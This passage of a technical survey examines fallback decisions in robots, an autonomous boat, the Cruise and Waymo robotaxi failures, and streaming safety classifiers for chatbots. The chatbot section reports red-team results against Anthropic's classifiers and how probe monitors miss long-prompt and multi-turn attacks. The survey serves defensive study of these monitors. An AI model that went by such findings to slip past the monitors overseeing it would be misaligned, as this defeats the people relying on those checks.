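The failure modes have the highest score in every column, and Ganai and colleagues conclude that their method is more accurate than asking a large model. But the highest score comes from a different embedding model in each column. An engineer has to choose one embedding model before knowing the results, and o3-mini was more consistent than any of the three.

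Balanced accuracy also doesn't show which errors each method makes. On the ANYmal data, Qwen2 missed 18% of the dangerous scenes and wrongly flagged 2% of the safe ones. o3-mini missed 5% and wrongly flagged 20%, while o4-mini missed none but wrongly flagged 30%. If a false alarm only makes the robot take a detour, o4-mini's errors might be preferable, provided the robot can wait 2.7 s for an answer.

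Ganai and colleagues increased the number of failure modes from 1 to 50 in tests on written drone scenes, and the classifiers generally became better at separating dangerous scenes from safe ones. This suggests that the added failure modes were mostly relevant.

They then simulated a drone that had to land on a city roof, with people, fire engines and traffic cones on some of the buildings. FORTRESS produced safe plans in more than 90% of cases, and in the rest every roof had a hazard on it. A version of AESOP sometimes flew close to hazards on the way to its landing point. Another method, which kept 4 m away from every detected object, dangerous or not, often found no path. To make the comparison fair, the researchers had given the other two methods FORTRESS's landing points and planner. The experiment therefore tests whether avoiding hazards selectively helps, but doesn't test AESOP's detector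 or its planning for the delay.

### What each design leaves uncovered

| Situation | AESOP | FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing that something is wrong | built-in detector | needs a separate monitor |
| A danger that resembles normal scenes | no alarm | caught after an alarm if it is close to a listed failure mode |
| A danger that nobody anticipated | alarm if it looks unfamiliar | missed unless it resembles a listed failure mode |
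| A hazard at the fallback or on the way to it | not checked by the planner | avoided if flagged |
| Time between alarm and decision | covered by the theorem, up to K steps | short, but without a matching guarantee |

The two designs could be combined, with AESOP's detector providing the alarm that FORTRESS needs. They would still share a weakness, because an object that the object detector misses or mislabels does not appear in the text, and no later step can recover it. The stored landing points can also become outdated, for example when people walk onto an empty roof. In its test with a real drone, FORTRESS therefore checked the stored points against its list of dangers before using them. But it treats hazards as fixed circles around objects, so it does not predict where a moving hazard will be.

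Neither design fully handles the case where no acceptable fallback exists. *AutoAgent0* (2026), a driving system, brakes if none of its recovery paths passes a safety check, but according to its description, this braking does not carry the same assurance as a checked path. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) proposes that a robot first try a stop that engineers have verified in advance. If that fails, the robot backs up to an earlier position, then searches more widely for a path, and finally asks a human to take over. The paper also recommends reporting a robot's collision rate together with how often it falls back, which the flight tests of AESOP and FORTRESS do not report.

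### Choosing the right fallback: a test at sea

Some of the same researchers later measured whether a model chooses a sensible fallback, a question AESOP had left open. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for a small autonomous boat under remote supervision. After an alarm, the system draws up to 15 short paths across open water on the camera image, and a vision-language model picks one or tells the boat to hold its position. If the reply is invalid or late, the boat holds its position and notifies the operator, who can take control at any time. AESOP had no such default for late replies.

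The researchers used 40 harbour scenes with diver flags, people in the water, fires and warning signs. At least 11 people judged each scene, and a path counted as acceptable if 60% of them accepted it. OpenAI's GPT-5, at a low reasoning setting and with a majority vote over three replies, chose an acceptable action in 68% of scenes. Holding position every time was acceptable in 45% of scenes, and always taking the path furthest to starboard was acceptable in 50%. With only 40 scenes, the margins of error overlap. The researchers also picked this model because it had scored best on those same scenes, so its real advantage may be smaller.

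Describing a scene was easier than acting on it. GPT-5 at its medium and high reasoning settings had the highest score, 0.87 out of 1, for recognising the hazard, its implications and a suitable response in general terms. The grader was also GPT-5, at a low setting, so it may have favoured GPT-5's answers. Longer reasoning added little. GPT-4.1 scored 0.83 in 5.7 s, while GPT-5 at its highest setting took 59 s to score 0.87. Most of the poor descriptions concerned small, inconspicuous signs such as diver flags, and reasoning cannot help if the model does not detect the sign.

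In five trials on the water, the system worked from alarm to human takeover, but the researchers triggered each alarm by hand and the model took about 30 s to respond. Christensen and colleagues cite experiments on inland vessels in which operators needed more than 20 s to take over. The model may therefore respond only after the operator is steering, and the default action would have to keep the boat safe throughout the wait.

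### Learning from disturbances

A list of dangers written in advance can also be too long. In *Don't Fool Me Twice*, Ravie, Jong and colleagues (2026) criticise FORTRESS as too cautious because it labels objects only as hazardous or safe. They also criticise AESOP's detector for not identifying causes. When they had a model list possible hazards every 4 seconds during a 40-second episode, it produced 30 to 40 candidates. Only one had caused the disturbance, so fewer than 5% of the warnings were correct.

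When something pushes the robot off its path, the system sends a vision-language model the camera image and a description of the deviation to identify the likely cause, such as a fan. The system stores a vector for that object and uses the robot's movement to estimate how strong the disturbance is at different distances. When a similar object comes into view, the system recognises it with a fast similarity check instead of another query, and the planner keeps as much distance as the estimate requires. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash named about two possible causes per event, and 83% of its answers were correct.

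Ravie and colleagues cache known dangers, whereas AESOP caches normal scenes. Their cache grows during operation and contains only things that have affected this particular robot, so the robot has to survive its first encounter with each danger. That is acceptable for a draught from a fan or an open window, which pushes a drone slightly off course. The cache does not protect against a hazard that destroys the drone the first time, so the robot would still need a detector for unfamiliar scenes or a list of dangers prepared in advance.

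## Two robotaxi failures in San Francisco: Cruise in 2023 and Waymo in 2025

When the autonomous boat in the previous section receives no usable answer, it holds its position and alerts an operator. Driverless taxis have a similar fallback called the minimal risk condition, a stopped state that an automated vehicle enters when it cannot or should not continue its trip. The term comes from J3016, a recommended practice of the engineering association SAE International, which describes a "stable stopped" condition that reduces the risk of a crash. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, notes that the remaining risk need not be the lowest possible and that J3016 is not presented as a safety standard.

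In December 2022 NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation into robotaxis from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, that braked too hard or became immobile, because both can increase the risk of a crash. The CPUC, the California commission that licenses paid robotaxi rides, has even used the term "minimal risk conditions" for cases where a Cruise car blocks a traffic, bicycle or transit lane.

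A robotaxi has to decide whether to stop where it is, pull over first or keep driving. In 2023 a Cruise car pulled over when it should have stayed where it was, and in 2025 many Waymo cars stood still even though they could have kept driving.

### The Cruise crash, second by second

After the crash, Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its dealings with regulators, and the engineering firm Exponent analysed the technical causes. Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, merged the timelines from their reports. The law scholar Smith (2024) points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and General Motors. The public version of Exponent's analysis is heavily redacted. Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports present the most favourable picture possible. The admissions of error in the reports are therefore more credible than the defence of the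 car.

On the evening of October 2, 2023, an empty Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver waited side by side at a red light. When it turned green, both accelerated toward the crosswalk on the far side of the intersection, where a pedestrian was about to cross against her signal. The times in the table count from the moment the Cruise car hit her.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 s | The pedestrian enters the crosswalk. The Cruise car is moving at about 5.5 mph. |
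| −5.3 s | She leaves the Cruise car's lane. The car has reached about 13.5 mph. |
| −4.7 s | Oncoming traffic blocks her way, and she stops in the Nissan's lane. |
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph. |
| −2.0 s | The Cruise car stops tracking her reliably. |
| −0.78 s | The impact has thrown her into the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 ft ahead. The car is moving at 18.4 mph. |
| −0.41 s | The car's collision checker predicts an imminent collision. |
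| −0.25 s | The car sends commands to brake and steer. Its speed is 19.1 mph. |
| 0 s | The car hits her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h). |
| 0.23 s | Its left front wheel runs over her. |
| 1.78 s | The car comes to a stop. |
| 1.83 s | It starts to pull over, with the pedestrian underneath. |
| 5.8 s | It reacts to a slipping wheel and begins to slow down. |
| 8.8 s | It stops for good. |

The car dragged her about 20 ft (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h).

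The Cruise car had sped up by 8 mph while the pedestrian was crossing its lane, because a machine-learned model predicted that she would be out of the way in time. The prediction was right, but the higher speed left less time to react to a surprise. At 4.8 s before the Cruise car hit her, the software's predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but the software did not consider that the two might collide.

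According to Exponent's analysis, the car would have avoided the woman completely if it had started braking when she entered its lane, although Cruise said that the car "unavoidably" struck her. If the brakes could slow the car by 8 m/s² and she lay still, the formula from the first section gives a time budget of 0.80 − 0.51, or about 0.3 s. The car sent its braking command after 0.53 s.

The Cruise car's software had lost track of the pedestrian, but it detected something in the road ahead. The car braked for this unidentified obstacle, which the software treated as a possible person.

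### Why the car moved again

Once the car had stopped, it faced a bounded emergency decision between staying in place and pulling over. Carrier Management (2024), citing Exponent's findings, reports that the car could have stayed where it was but mistook the frontal impact for a side collision and moved ahead. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) also attributes the pullover to this misclassification.

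The classification depended on where the software had placed the pedestrian just before the impact. She was so close that the car's own body hid much of her from its lidar. Her feet and lower legs stayed visible in a side camera from the impact to the final stop, but the software detected them only briefly and did not identify or track them. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that the car also misjudged its location and did not recognise that it was already in the lane next to the curb. Pulling over would therefore have gained very little even if nobody had been underneath.

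A simpler check limited the harm. The woman's body resisted the car's motion, and one of its front wheels began to spin. The software treated this as a fault and brought the car gradually to a stop, without identifying the cause. Otherwise the car might have dragged her up to 100 ft. This kind of check reacts to abnormal motion whatever the cause, so it can catch situations that no designer listed. But in this case it reacted only about four seconds after the car started moving, and the car took another three seconds to stop.

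### The case missing from the pullover rule

Poor prediction and late braking contributed to the collision, but the gap in the fallback's coverage was in the rule for what to do afterwards. That rule allowed the car to move based on a classification, even though the software did not know the location of the person it might have hit. The car had braked because the obstacle might be a person, but two seconds later it drove off as if it had ruled that out.

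Cruise employees called the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such an impact "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". A rule such as "after hitting anything that may be a person, stay still until that person's position is known" covers this sequence, which few designers would have predicted, and others that nobody has imagined. Koopman recommends a condition of this kind and a brief wait for remote assistance before the car moves.

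The wait would have been short, because Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, little more than three seconds after it had stopped. They could see the woman on the hood in a slightly delayed video and hear the bumps, but by then the car was already pulling over. They might still have made a mistake, since Cruise at first logged the crash as minor based on their description, but the car would have been standing still while they decided.

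Koopman suspects that public pressure influenced the design. Cruise's cars had repeatedly blocked streets in the months before the crash, and critics had complained loudly, so the company had a strong reason to clear stopped cars quickly.

### The recall

Cruise recalled the software that makes this decision, its Collision Detection Subsystem, on November 7, 2023, according to NHTSA. NHTSA quotes Cruise as saying that after certain collisions, the car might try to pull over "instead of remaining stationary". The NHTSA recall notice lists 950 copies of the software, produced between October 2021 and October 2023, all with the defect.

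A repair that matches this description changes which collisions make the car pull over. It would not make the car slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk or track someone hit by another vehicle. NHTSA was examining Cruise's caution around pedestrians in a separate investigation, opened after reports of other incidents.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits on October 24. Two days later the company paused its whole driverless fleet, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report*. Koopman argues that Cruise lost its permits mainly because it had not plainly told regulators about the dragging, and less because of the crash. Cruise later ceased operations.

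### Waymo's dark traffic lights

Waymo's rule of treating dark traffic lights as four-way stops suited the power cut of December 20, 2025. But a car that asked a remote assistant for confirmation waited until someone answered. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was much smaller, and that they had worked in smaller outages.

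Waymo described the day in more detail in a filing to the CPUC (Waymo, 2026). Its cars detected the first dark signals around noon and had little trouble with them for several hours. At about 3 p.m. the company began calling some cars back because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m. confirmation requests rose well above normal and answers took longer, so some cars remained at the intersections. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

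Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They had 1,593 "stoppage events", which the CPUC defines as stops of at least 120 seconds in which a car cannot proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of them, the car eventually drove on by itself. People had to retrieve cars in at least 63 cases, according to the SFCTA, the county's transportation authority.

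A small increase in requests can cause very long delays. Waymo declined to tell the city how many remote operators it has for its fleet, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 20 assistants each need 20 seconds per request, so together they can answer 60 per minute. If the cars send 50 requests per minute, most get an answer quickly. If they send 70, the queue grows by ten every minute. After 12 minutes, 120 cars are waiting, and the last one will wait two minutes, long enough to count as a stoppage event.

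A waiting car sends no new requests, so the queue grows more slowly, but the car may block other traffic. A post at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) observed that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. An assistant who handles each car separately may clear one to proceed and then find that its path is blocked.

### When the emergency line was busy too

Dispatchers and firefighters who needed a car moved had to call a different team through Waymo's first-responder hotline, which was also overloaded. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed on behalf of the city's emergency services, records 31 calls to the hotline between about 3 and 8 p.m. The calls totaled two hours and 36 minutes, most of it on hold. One caller spent 53 minutes on the line.

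The consequences were serious in at least two cases. An ambulance sent out at 5:14 p.m. encountered a disabled Waymo car. City staff called the hotline at 5:28 and again at 5:55, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. At 5:32 p.m. firefighters set out for a burning building near Grant Avenue, and the city messaged robotaxi companies to avoid the area, but a Waymo car still blocked one of the fire units. A dispatcher called at 5:43 and was still on hold ten minutes later.

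Some failures came well before the afternoon surge in requests. A Waymo car was already in the way when the first firefighters reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m. Six months earlier, during another emergency, dispatchers had called the same hotline five times without getting an effective response. The power cut therefore exposed an existing weakness in how the city could reach Waymo, as well as the shortage of remote assistants.

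Suspending the service also did not clear the streets at once. Most of the incidents reported to the city occurred between 6 and 8 p.m. The cars no longer took new passengers, but they still had to find parking or drive back to a depot through the same congested streets. Waymo's chief executive told the mayor at 8:24 p.m. that the locations he had reported had been clear since before 7, according to texts published by Mass Transit.

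### Changes and regulation in 2026

Waymo can now mark a region as having a blackout. Cars there are then prepared for dark traffic lights and send fewer requests. An internal alert also warns staff when requests about dark traffic lights suddenly increase. At a city hearing in March, the company apologised and said it had given its hotline staff more training and introduced a system for handling the most urgent problems first.

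Marking a blackout is a sensible fix because it removes an uncertainty that hundreds of cars share. But it covers only dead traffic lights, and an earthquake could produce many other kinds of requests at once, including some for which the cars have no usable rule. Koopman told Cyprus Mail that regulators should require proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake. In the same article, Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA adviser, called for federal rules that guarantee backup remote staff.

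San Francisco asked the CPUC and the DMV to require emergency plans that robotaxi companies test with local agencies and expand as their fleets grow. In response to the CPUC's questions, Waymo said the outage raised no safety or reliability issue that the commission's new rules needed to address, because Waymo had already identified the improvements it needed. The company has an interest in this position, and its own count of 1,593 long stops makes the claim hard to accept.

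Waymo's cars caused trouble again on July 4th by making a holiday traffic jam worse, and the mayor turned to the state for a remedy (Barmann, 2026, *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*). In August, the CPUC allowed Waymo to expand its service across the Bay Area and to other parts of California (Maxwell, 2026, *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area*).

In November 2026 the DMV ordered Waymo off California's freeways because of an "imminent hazard". According to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026), the order followed encounters with construction zones on Highway 101, so it concerned a different weakness from the one in the power cut. The same month, Waymo reduced its fleet ahead of heavy rain that flooded streets and paused service at about 11 a.m., but two cars still got stuck, one of them in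 a flooded intersection (The Machine Record, *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, 2026). By contrast, during the power cut the company had kept taking passengers for almost six hours after the first signals went dark.

### Why the reports give no failure rate

Dividing Waymo's 1,593 stoppages by the 7,000 dark signals that its cars crossed does not give a failure rate, because the two figures were counted on different bases. The stoppages include cars caught in ordinary congestion and exclude waits shorter than two minutes. The 7,000 crossings include only successful ones, not all attempts, and Waymo does not say how many of them required confirmation.

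Even simple counts are easy to misread. The SFCTA wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but only 829 were in the area. The higher figure is the number of stops, about two per car. The city identified 42 incidents from calls and staff reports, compared with six on the previous Saturday. The increase is evidence of disruption, but the city considers 42 an undercount because employees busy with the emergency did not record everything. Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had moved, while the city had records of at least four such incidents.

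There is no figure for how often a Cruise car misread a collision and pulled over without hurting anyone. If that had happened in 20 earlier collisions, a dragging would look like a rare result of a common error, but if it had never happened before, the error itself might be rare. The 100% in the recall notice is the share of software copies that contained the defect, not the share of collisions that would trigger it. Incident reports mostly describe the worst outcomes because harmless errors seldom lead to an investigation.

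Incident reports are much better at showing how a failure happens than how often. Exponent's data give the order of events to within hundredths of a second, and one such record can prove that a car can stop, misclassify the collision and move again before a human sees it. Engineers can repair that fault without knowing how common it is, but they need the rate to decide whether the repaired car is safe enough to carry passengers.

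### Acting at once or waiting for an answer

The Cruise car acted on a wrong classification a twentieth of a second after stopping, when waiting a few seconds would have done almost no harm. The Waymo cars had a rule that worked at thousands of intersections, but they also waited for help from people who were too busy to answer. An engineer who knew only about the Cruise crash might make cars ask for help more often, which would have lengthened the queue of requests during the power cut, while one who knew only about the power cut might let cars move sooner after a collision.

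The better choice depends on how much harm a wrong action can do and how quickly the harm from waiting grows. Driving over a person is irreversible. One car waiting ten seconds at a dark traffic signal does little harm, but many cars waiting several minutes can keep an ambulance from reaching a patient. A Waymo car may therefore be right to wait at first but wrong to keep waiting.

One solution is to set a time limit on the request and choose in advance what the car will do when it runs out. After a collision that may have involved a person, the car would stay where it is, however long the answer takes. At a dark traffic light, after a set time, it could treat the intersection as a four-way stop and cross, or move out of the intersection and park.

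The 7,000 successful crossings don't show how risky the crossing option is. Cars request confirmation when their software is uncertain, so the intersections where they do so are probably harder than average. Whether a car could safely proceed without an answer depends on how often remote staff refuse, and Waymo's filing gives no figure for this. If staff almost never refuse, confirmation adds delay and very little safety. But if they refuse one request in ten, letting cars proceed after a time limit would send some of them into intersections that staff would have told them not to enter.

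## Small classifiers that screen a chatbot's conversations

A chatbot that waits for an answer only delays its user, while a waiting Waymo car can block a street. But a chatbot cannot take back a sentence that the user has already read. Most chatbots stream their replies, displaying each token (a word or part of a word) as the model generates it, so a safety check that starts when the reply is complete is too late to keep the user from reading harmful text.

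### The deadline in streamed text

Suppose a chatbot generates 50 tokens per second, displays each one immediately, and has a safety classifier check them in batches of 25. If each check takes 0.2 s, the user can receive up to 35 harmful tokens before the classifier stops the reply. With a larger reviewer that takes 4 s, the user could receive up to 225 tokens, or roughly 170 words.

Chatbot designers, unlike car designers, can postpone the deadline by holding back each batch of text until the check has cleared it. A 0.2 s check then delays the text by at most 0.7 s, and the reply still appears at its normal speed. A 4 s check that handles one batch at a time would slow the reply to an eighth of that speed, which few users would accept.

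*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic screens streamed replies for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company generates training examples from a "constitution", a set of written rules about permitted and forbidden content. An exchange classifier assesses the user's message, then checks the reply in batches as the model generates it, always together with the message. A single flag blocks the rest of the reply, so the emergency decision is only whether to continue or stop. Each batch is another chance for a false alarm, so false alarms add up over a long reply, as they do over the steps of an agent's run.

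### What a cascade costs

Anthropic's earlier system used one classifier for the user's message and another for the reply. Replacing them with a single exchange classifier made the system more robust but increased its computing cost by 50%. Cunningham and colleagues then built a two-stage cascade to lower the cost. Its average cost per exchange is

average cost = c₁ + e·c₂

where c₁ is the cost of the first stage, c₂ is the cost of the second, and e is the share of traffic that the first stage escalates. The first-stage classifier cost about a third as much as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. With c₂ set to 1, the average cost is 0.333 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.433, and the first stage accounts for 0.333/0.433, or 77%.

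Most of the money went to the cheap first-stage classifier because it ran on every exchange. Escalating half as many exchanges would have saved 12% of the total cost, and escalating none would have saved 23%. Cutting the first-stage classifier's cost by 90% would have saved 69%.

The two-stage version used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier, mainly because of a newer second-stage classifier and more efficient software. Those changes cut compute by a factor of three, which leaves a factor of about 1.8 for the cascade. The formula predicts 2.3 for the cascade, so the published inputs are evidently rough.

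### A probe that reuses the main model's work

A language model computes thousands of numbers, called activations, at each of its layers for every token, and normally discards them after use. An activation probe is a very small classifier that takes these numbers as input, so the main model has already done most of the computation the probe relies on.

Let ψₜ be the list of activations from all layers at token t. The probe has one weight for each activation, collected in W, and a constant b. It computes a score z and converts it into a probability p that the exchange is harmful:

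zₜ = Wᵀψₜ + b

pₜ = σ(zₜ) = 1/(1 + e^(−zₜ))

The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds the products and the constant to get a score, and converts that score to a probability between 0 and 1. A score of −4 gives a probability of about 2%, 0 gives 50%, and 4 gives about 98%. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, this takes about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

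A single token can produce a misleading score, so during training Cunningham and colleagues average the scores over a window of M tokens:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋ₘ₊₁)/M, with M = 16

If fifteen tokens score −4 and one scores 20, the average is −2.5 and the probability only about 8%, although the outlier alone would have triggered a flag. Averaging delays detection slightly. If the scores jump from −4 to 4 when harmful text begins, the average becomes positive only at the ninth harmful token, which takes 0.18 s at 50 tokens per second. Windows much shorter or longer than 16 tokens gave worse results. In operation, the system uses a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires storing only one number between tokens.

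Training was also difficult because each label applies to a whole exchange, and two exchanges may begin with the same harmless sentences and differ only in their endings. An ordinary training loss would push the probe toward 50% throughout the shared beginning. The researchers therefore weight each position in proportion to e^(z̄ₜ), where z̄ₜ is its average score. A position with a score of 4 then counts about 3,000 times as much as one with −4, so the probe incurs almost no penalty for rating the harmless beginning of a harmful exchange as harmless, but a heavy one for a confident alarm in a harmless exchange.

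Cunningham and colleagues compared the probe with separate classifiers on about 7,000 recorded attempts to obtain weapons information. They set every classifier to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The probe missed about 1.4% of the attacks. It did better than the first-stage classifier from the two-stage version and almost as well as the second-stage one, which was fine-tuned from Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific questions.

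The probe and the Haiku classifier also tended to make different mistakes, so the final system combines them. If the probe's score exceeds a threshold, the exchange goes to the Haiku classifier, and the system computes

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

For example, a probe score of 3 and a classifier score of −5 combine to give −0.6, so the classifier can cancel a false alarm. As in any cascade, the classifier cannot correct a miss by the first stage.

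### Results on real traffic

Anthropic ran the final system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic throughout December 2025 in a shadow deployment, where the system scored real conversations without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which cleared more than 99% of those cases. The complete system flagged 0.05% of traffic, or one query in 2,000.

With a first stage that uses almost no compute, the compute formula gives 0.055, about an eighth of the two-stage version's 0.433, which matches the eightfold reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report. If they had kept the old first stage and lowered escalation to 5.5%, compute would have fallen by only about 10%. The single exchange classifier uses more than 40 times as much compute as the final system. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added compute at roughly 1% for traffic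 to Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the first system Anthropic published.

The same article calls 0.05% the refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper's figure covers all flagged queries, including harmful ones. As long as harmful queries are rare, the false-positive rate can hardly be higher than 0.05%. The figure doesn't measure how many harmful queries go unflagged.

To estimate how easily attackers could get through, Anthropic paid red-teamers, who test a system by trying to defeat it. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight test questions, with at least half the detail that an unprotected model provides.

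| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Relative computing cost | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate message and reply classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

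Red-teamers found weaknesses in all the earlier versions, and outside the bounty programme experts found further ones in the two-stage cascade.

The final system has the lowest vulnerability rate, but that rate is based on a single vulnerability. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. At the two-stage cascade's rate, that chance would be about 50%. Queries are also a crude measure of effort, since one person may send thousands while developing a single attack. In addition, Anthropic changed the rewards and half of the test questions between campaigns. The table is good evidence that the final system uses much less computation without an obvious loss of robustness, but it does not establish that the probe made the system more robust.

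Refusals also fell less than Anthropic's reported 87% suggests. That figure compares the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with 0.38% for the first published system, but the researchers' own version of that older design refused only 0.073%. Both intermediate versions refused slightly less than the final one.

The paper reports compute use but not latency, and it does not specify whether the chatbot holds back text while the second-stage classifier is working. If the chatbot does not, the user could read some harmful text before that classifier finishes.

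### Google DeepMind's probes and very long prompts

A probe that works on short conversations can fail almost completely on long ones. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to classify because they closely resemble ordinary security work. The probes check only the user's input.

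The long test prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, mostly harmless computer code. If a probe averages its scores over the whole prompt, a short harmful request barely affects the result. Taking the highest score instead avoids this, but then one misleading token is enough to cause a false alarm. The researchers' preferred probe takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average.

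| Classifier | Short harmless prompts flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, average over all tokens | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% |
| Probe, highest single scores (20-part version) | 1.12% | 82.1% | 9.5% | 0% | 20.9% |
| Probe, highest average over ten tokens | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% |
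| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted as a classifier | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% |

Training a probe directly on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The window solved most of the problem without that expense. It helped less with attacks that develop over several turns, and the preferred probe missed about twice as many of these as Gemini did. No method in the study was robust against attackers who adapt to it.

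The preferred probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a Gemini classifier. Kramár and colleagues also combined the two in a cascade with two thresholds, which allows prompts with low probe scores, blocks those with high scores, and sends only those in between to Gemini. When the probe sent about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cascade had a lower error than either classifier alone, although the error bars overlap. Even at about a fiftieth of Flash's cost, the cascade had a slightly lower error than Flash.

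The upper threshold helps when time is short because it lets the system block an obvious attack without waiting for the larger reviewer. Anthropic's cascade instead sends every exchange above its threshold to the second stage. This better protects harmless users when the probe wrongly gives their exchange a high score, but it also delays the blocking of obvious attacks.

Google has since put probes for cyberattack requests into its public Gemini service. Google evaluated a different kind of misuse with a different mix of tests, so its results cannot be ranked against Anthropic's.

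### A reviewer that applies a written policy

Changing what a trained classifier flags usually means collecting new examples and retraining it. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two openly available models, with 20 and 120 billion parameters, that instead take a written policy along with the text to be judged. They reason about how the policy applies, then give a verdict with an explanation. A video game forum, for example, could write its own rule about posts on cheating and revise it the same day.

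OpenAI recommends its reasoning model, gpt-oss-safeguard, when risks change quickly, when a subject is too nuanced for small classifiers, when there are too few examples to train one, or when a good explanation matters more than speed. But it found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and it suggests training one for more complex risks. These recommendations are consistent if the choice depends mainly on whether enough labelled examples exist. Developers would then use the reasoning model for a nuanced subject until they had enough good examples to train a classifier.

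OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares the two models only with other reasoning models, so the published tests do not show how large a trained classifier's advantage is. In the hardest test, a model had to judge a text correctly under several policies at once. The 120-billion-parameter version succeeded in 46.3% of cases and the 20-billion-parameter version in 43.6%, compared with 43.2% for OpenAI's much larger GPT-5 with reasoning. On two public datasets, the smaller version did as well as the larger one or slightly better.

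Speed remains the main obstacle. OpenAI's internal version, Safety Reasoner, has used up to 16% of total computing power in some product launches. For biology and self-harm, small classifiers with a low miss rate select the conversations that Safety Reasoner reviews. These classifiers filter by topic, unlike Anthropic's probe, which detects harm. A topic filter is easier to build, but it also escalates harmless conversations, such as biology homework, and each escalation adds to the e·c₂ term in the cost formula.

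OpenAI sometimes runs Safety Reasoner in the background while the conversation continues. The company can still intervene to limit further harm, for example from answers to follow-up questions, but the review comes too late to block the first harmful sentence, which the user may already have read.

### Are larger guard models better?

A guard model is a stand-alone classifier, usually a language model fine-tuned to separate safe from unsafe text. Most comparisons of guard models come from developers who include a model of their own. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) is an independent comparison. Young tested ten guard models from companies such as Meta, Google and Alibaba, with one to nine billion parameters, on 1,445 prompts.

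Larger models were not consistently more accurate. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, with eight billion parameters, was the most accurate at 85.3%. Only three models exceeded 80%, and the largest model, Google's ShieldGemma with nine billion parameters, was not one of them. The three Llama Guard models, with one, seven and eight billion parameters, let through 97–99% of harmless prompts but flagged only 4.5–21.8% of harmful ones.

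Qwen3Guard's accuracy fell from 91.0% on public test prompts to 33.8% on 145 prompts written for the study. Young suspects that developers had trained their models on the public prompts, but the new prompts were also of different kinds and may have been harder. The accuracy of IBM's five-billion-parameter Granite Guardian differed by only 6.5 percentage points between the two sets. Young proposes this stability as the main measure of a guard model, but a model that is equally bad on both sets would also look stable. Of the 145 new prompts, 135 were harmful, so a model that blocked everything would have scored 93% on them.

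His study does not compare latencies. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025) measured both accuracy and latency in a different task, in which a model must decide whether a series of actions violates a given policy:

| Model | Parameters | Accuracy | Time per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma | 2 billion | 57.4% | 33 ms |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | 42.5% | 165 ms |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | 42.4% | 175 ms |
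| Large general-purpose models | 70 to 72 billion | over 88% | 200–360 ms |
| PolicyGuard, trained for this task | 4 billion | 90.1% | 22.5 ms |

Larger general-purpose models did clearly better than those with three to eight billion parameters, which reached only 61–69%. But the fastest and most accurate model was a small one trained for the task. The same researchers made both this model and the benchmark, so its advantage could be smaller on other benchmarks. The Llama Guard models scored almost exactly what they would have scored by flagging every example, which suggests that they could not apply the policies at all.

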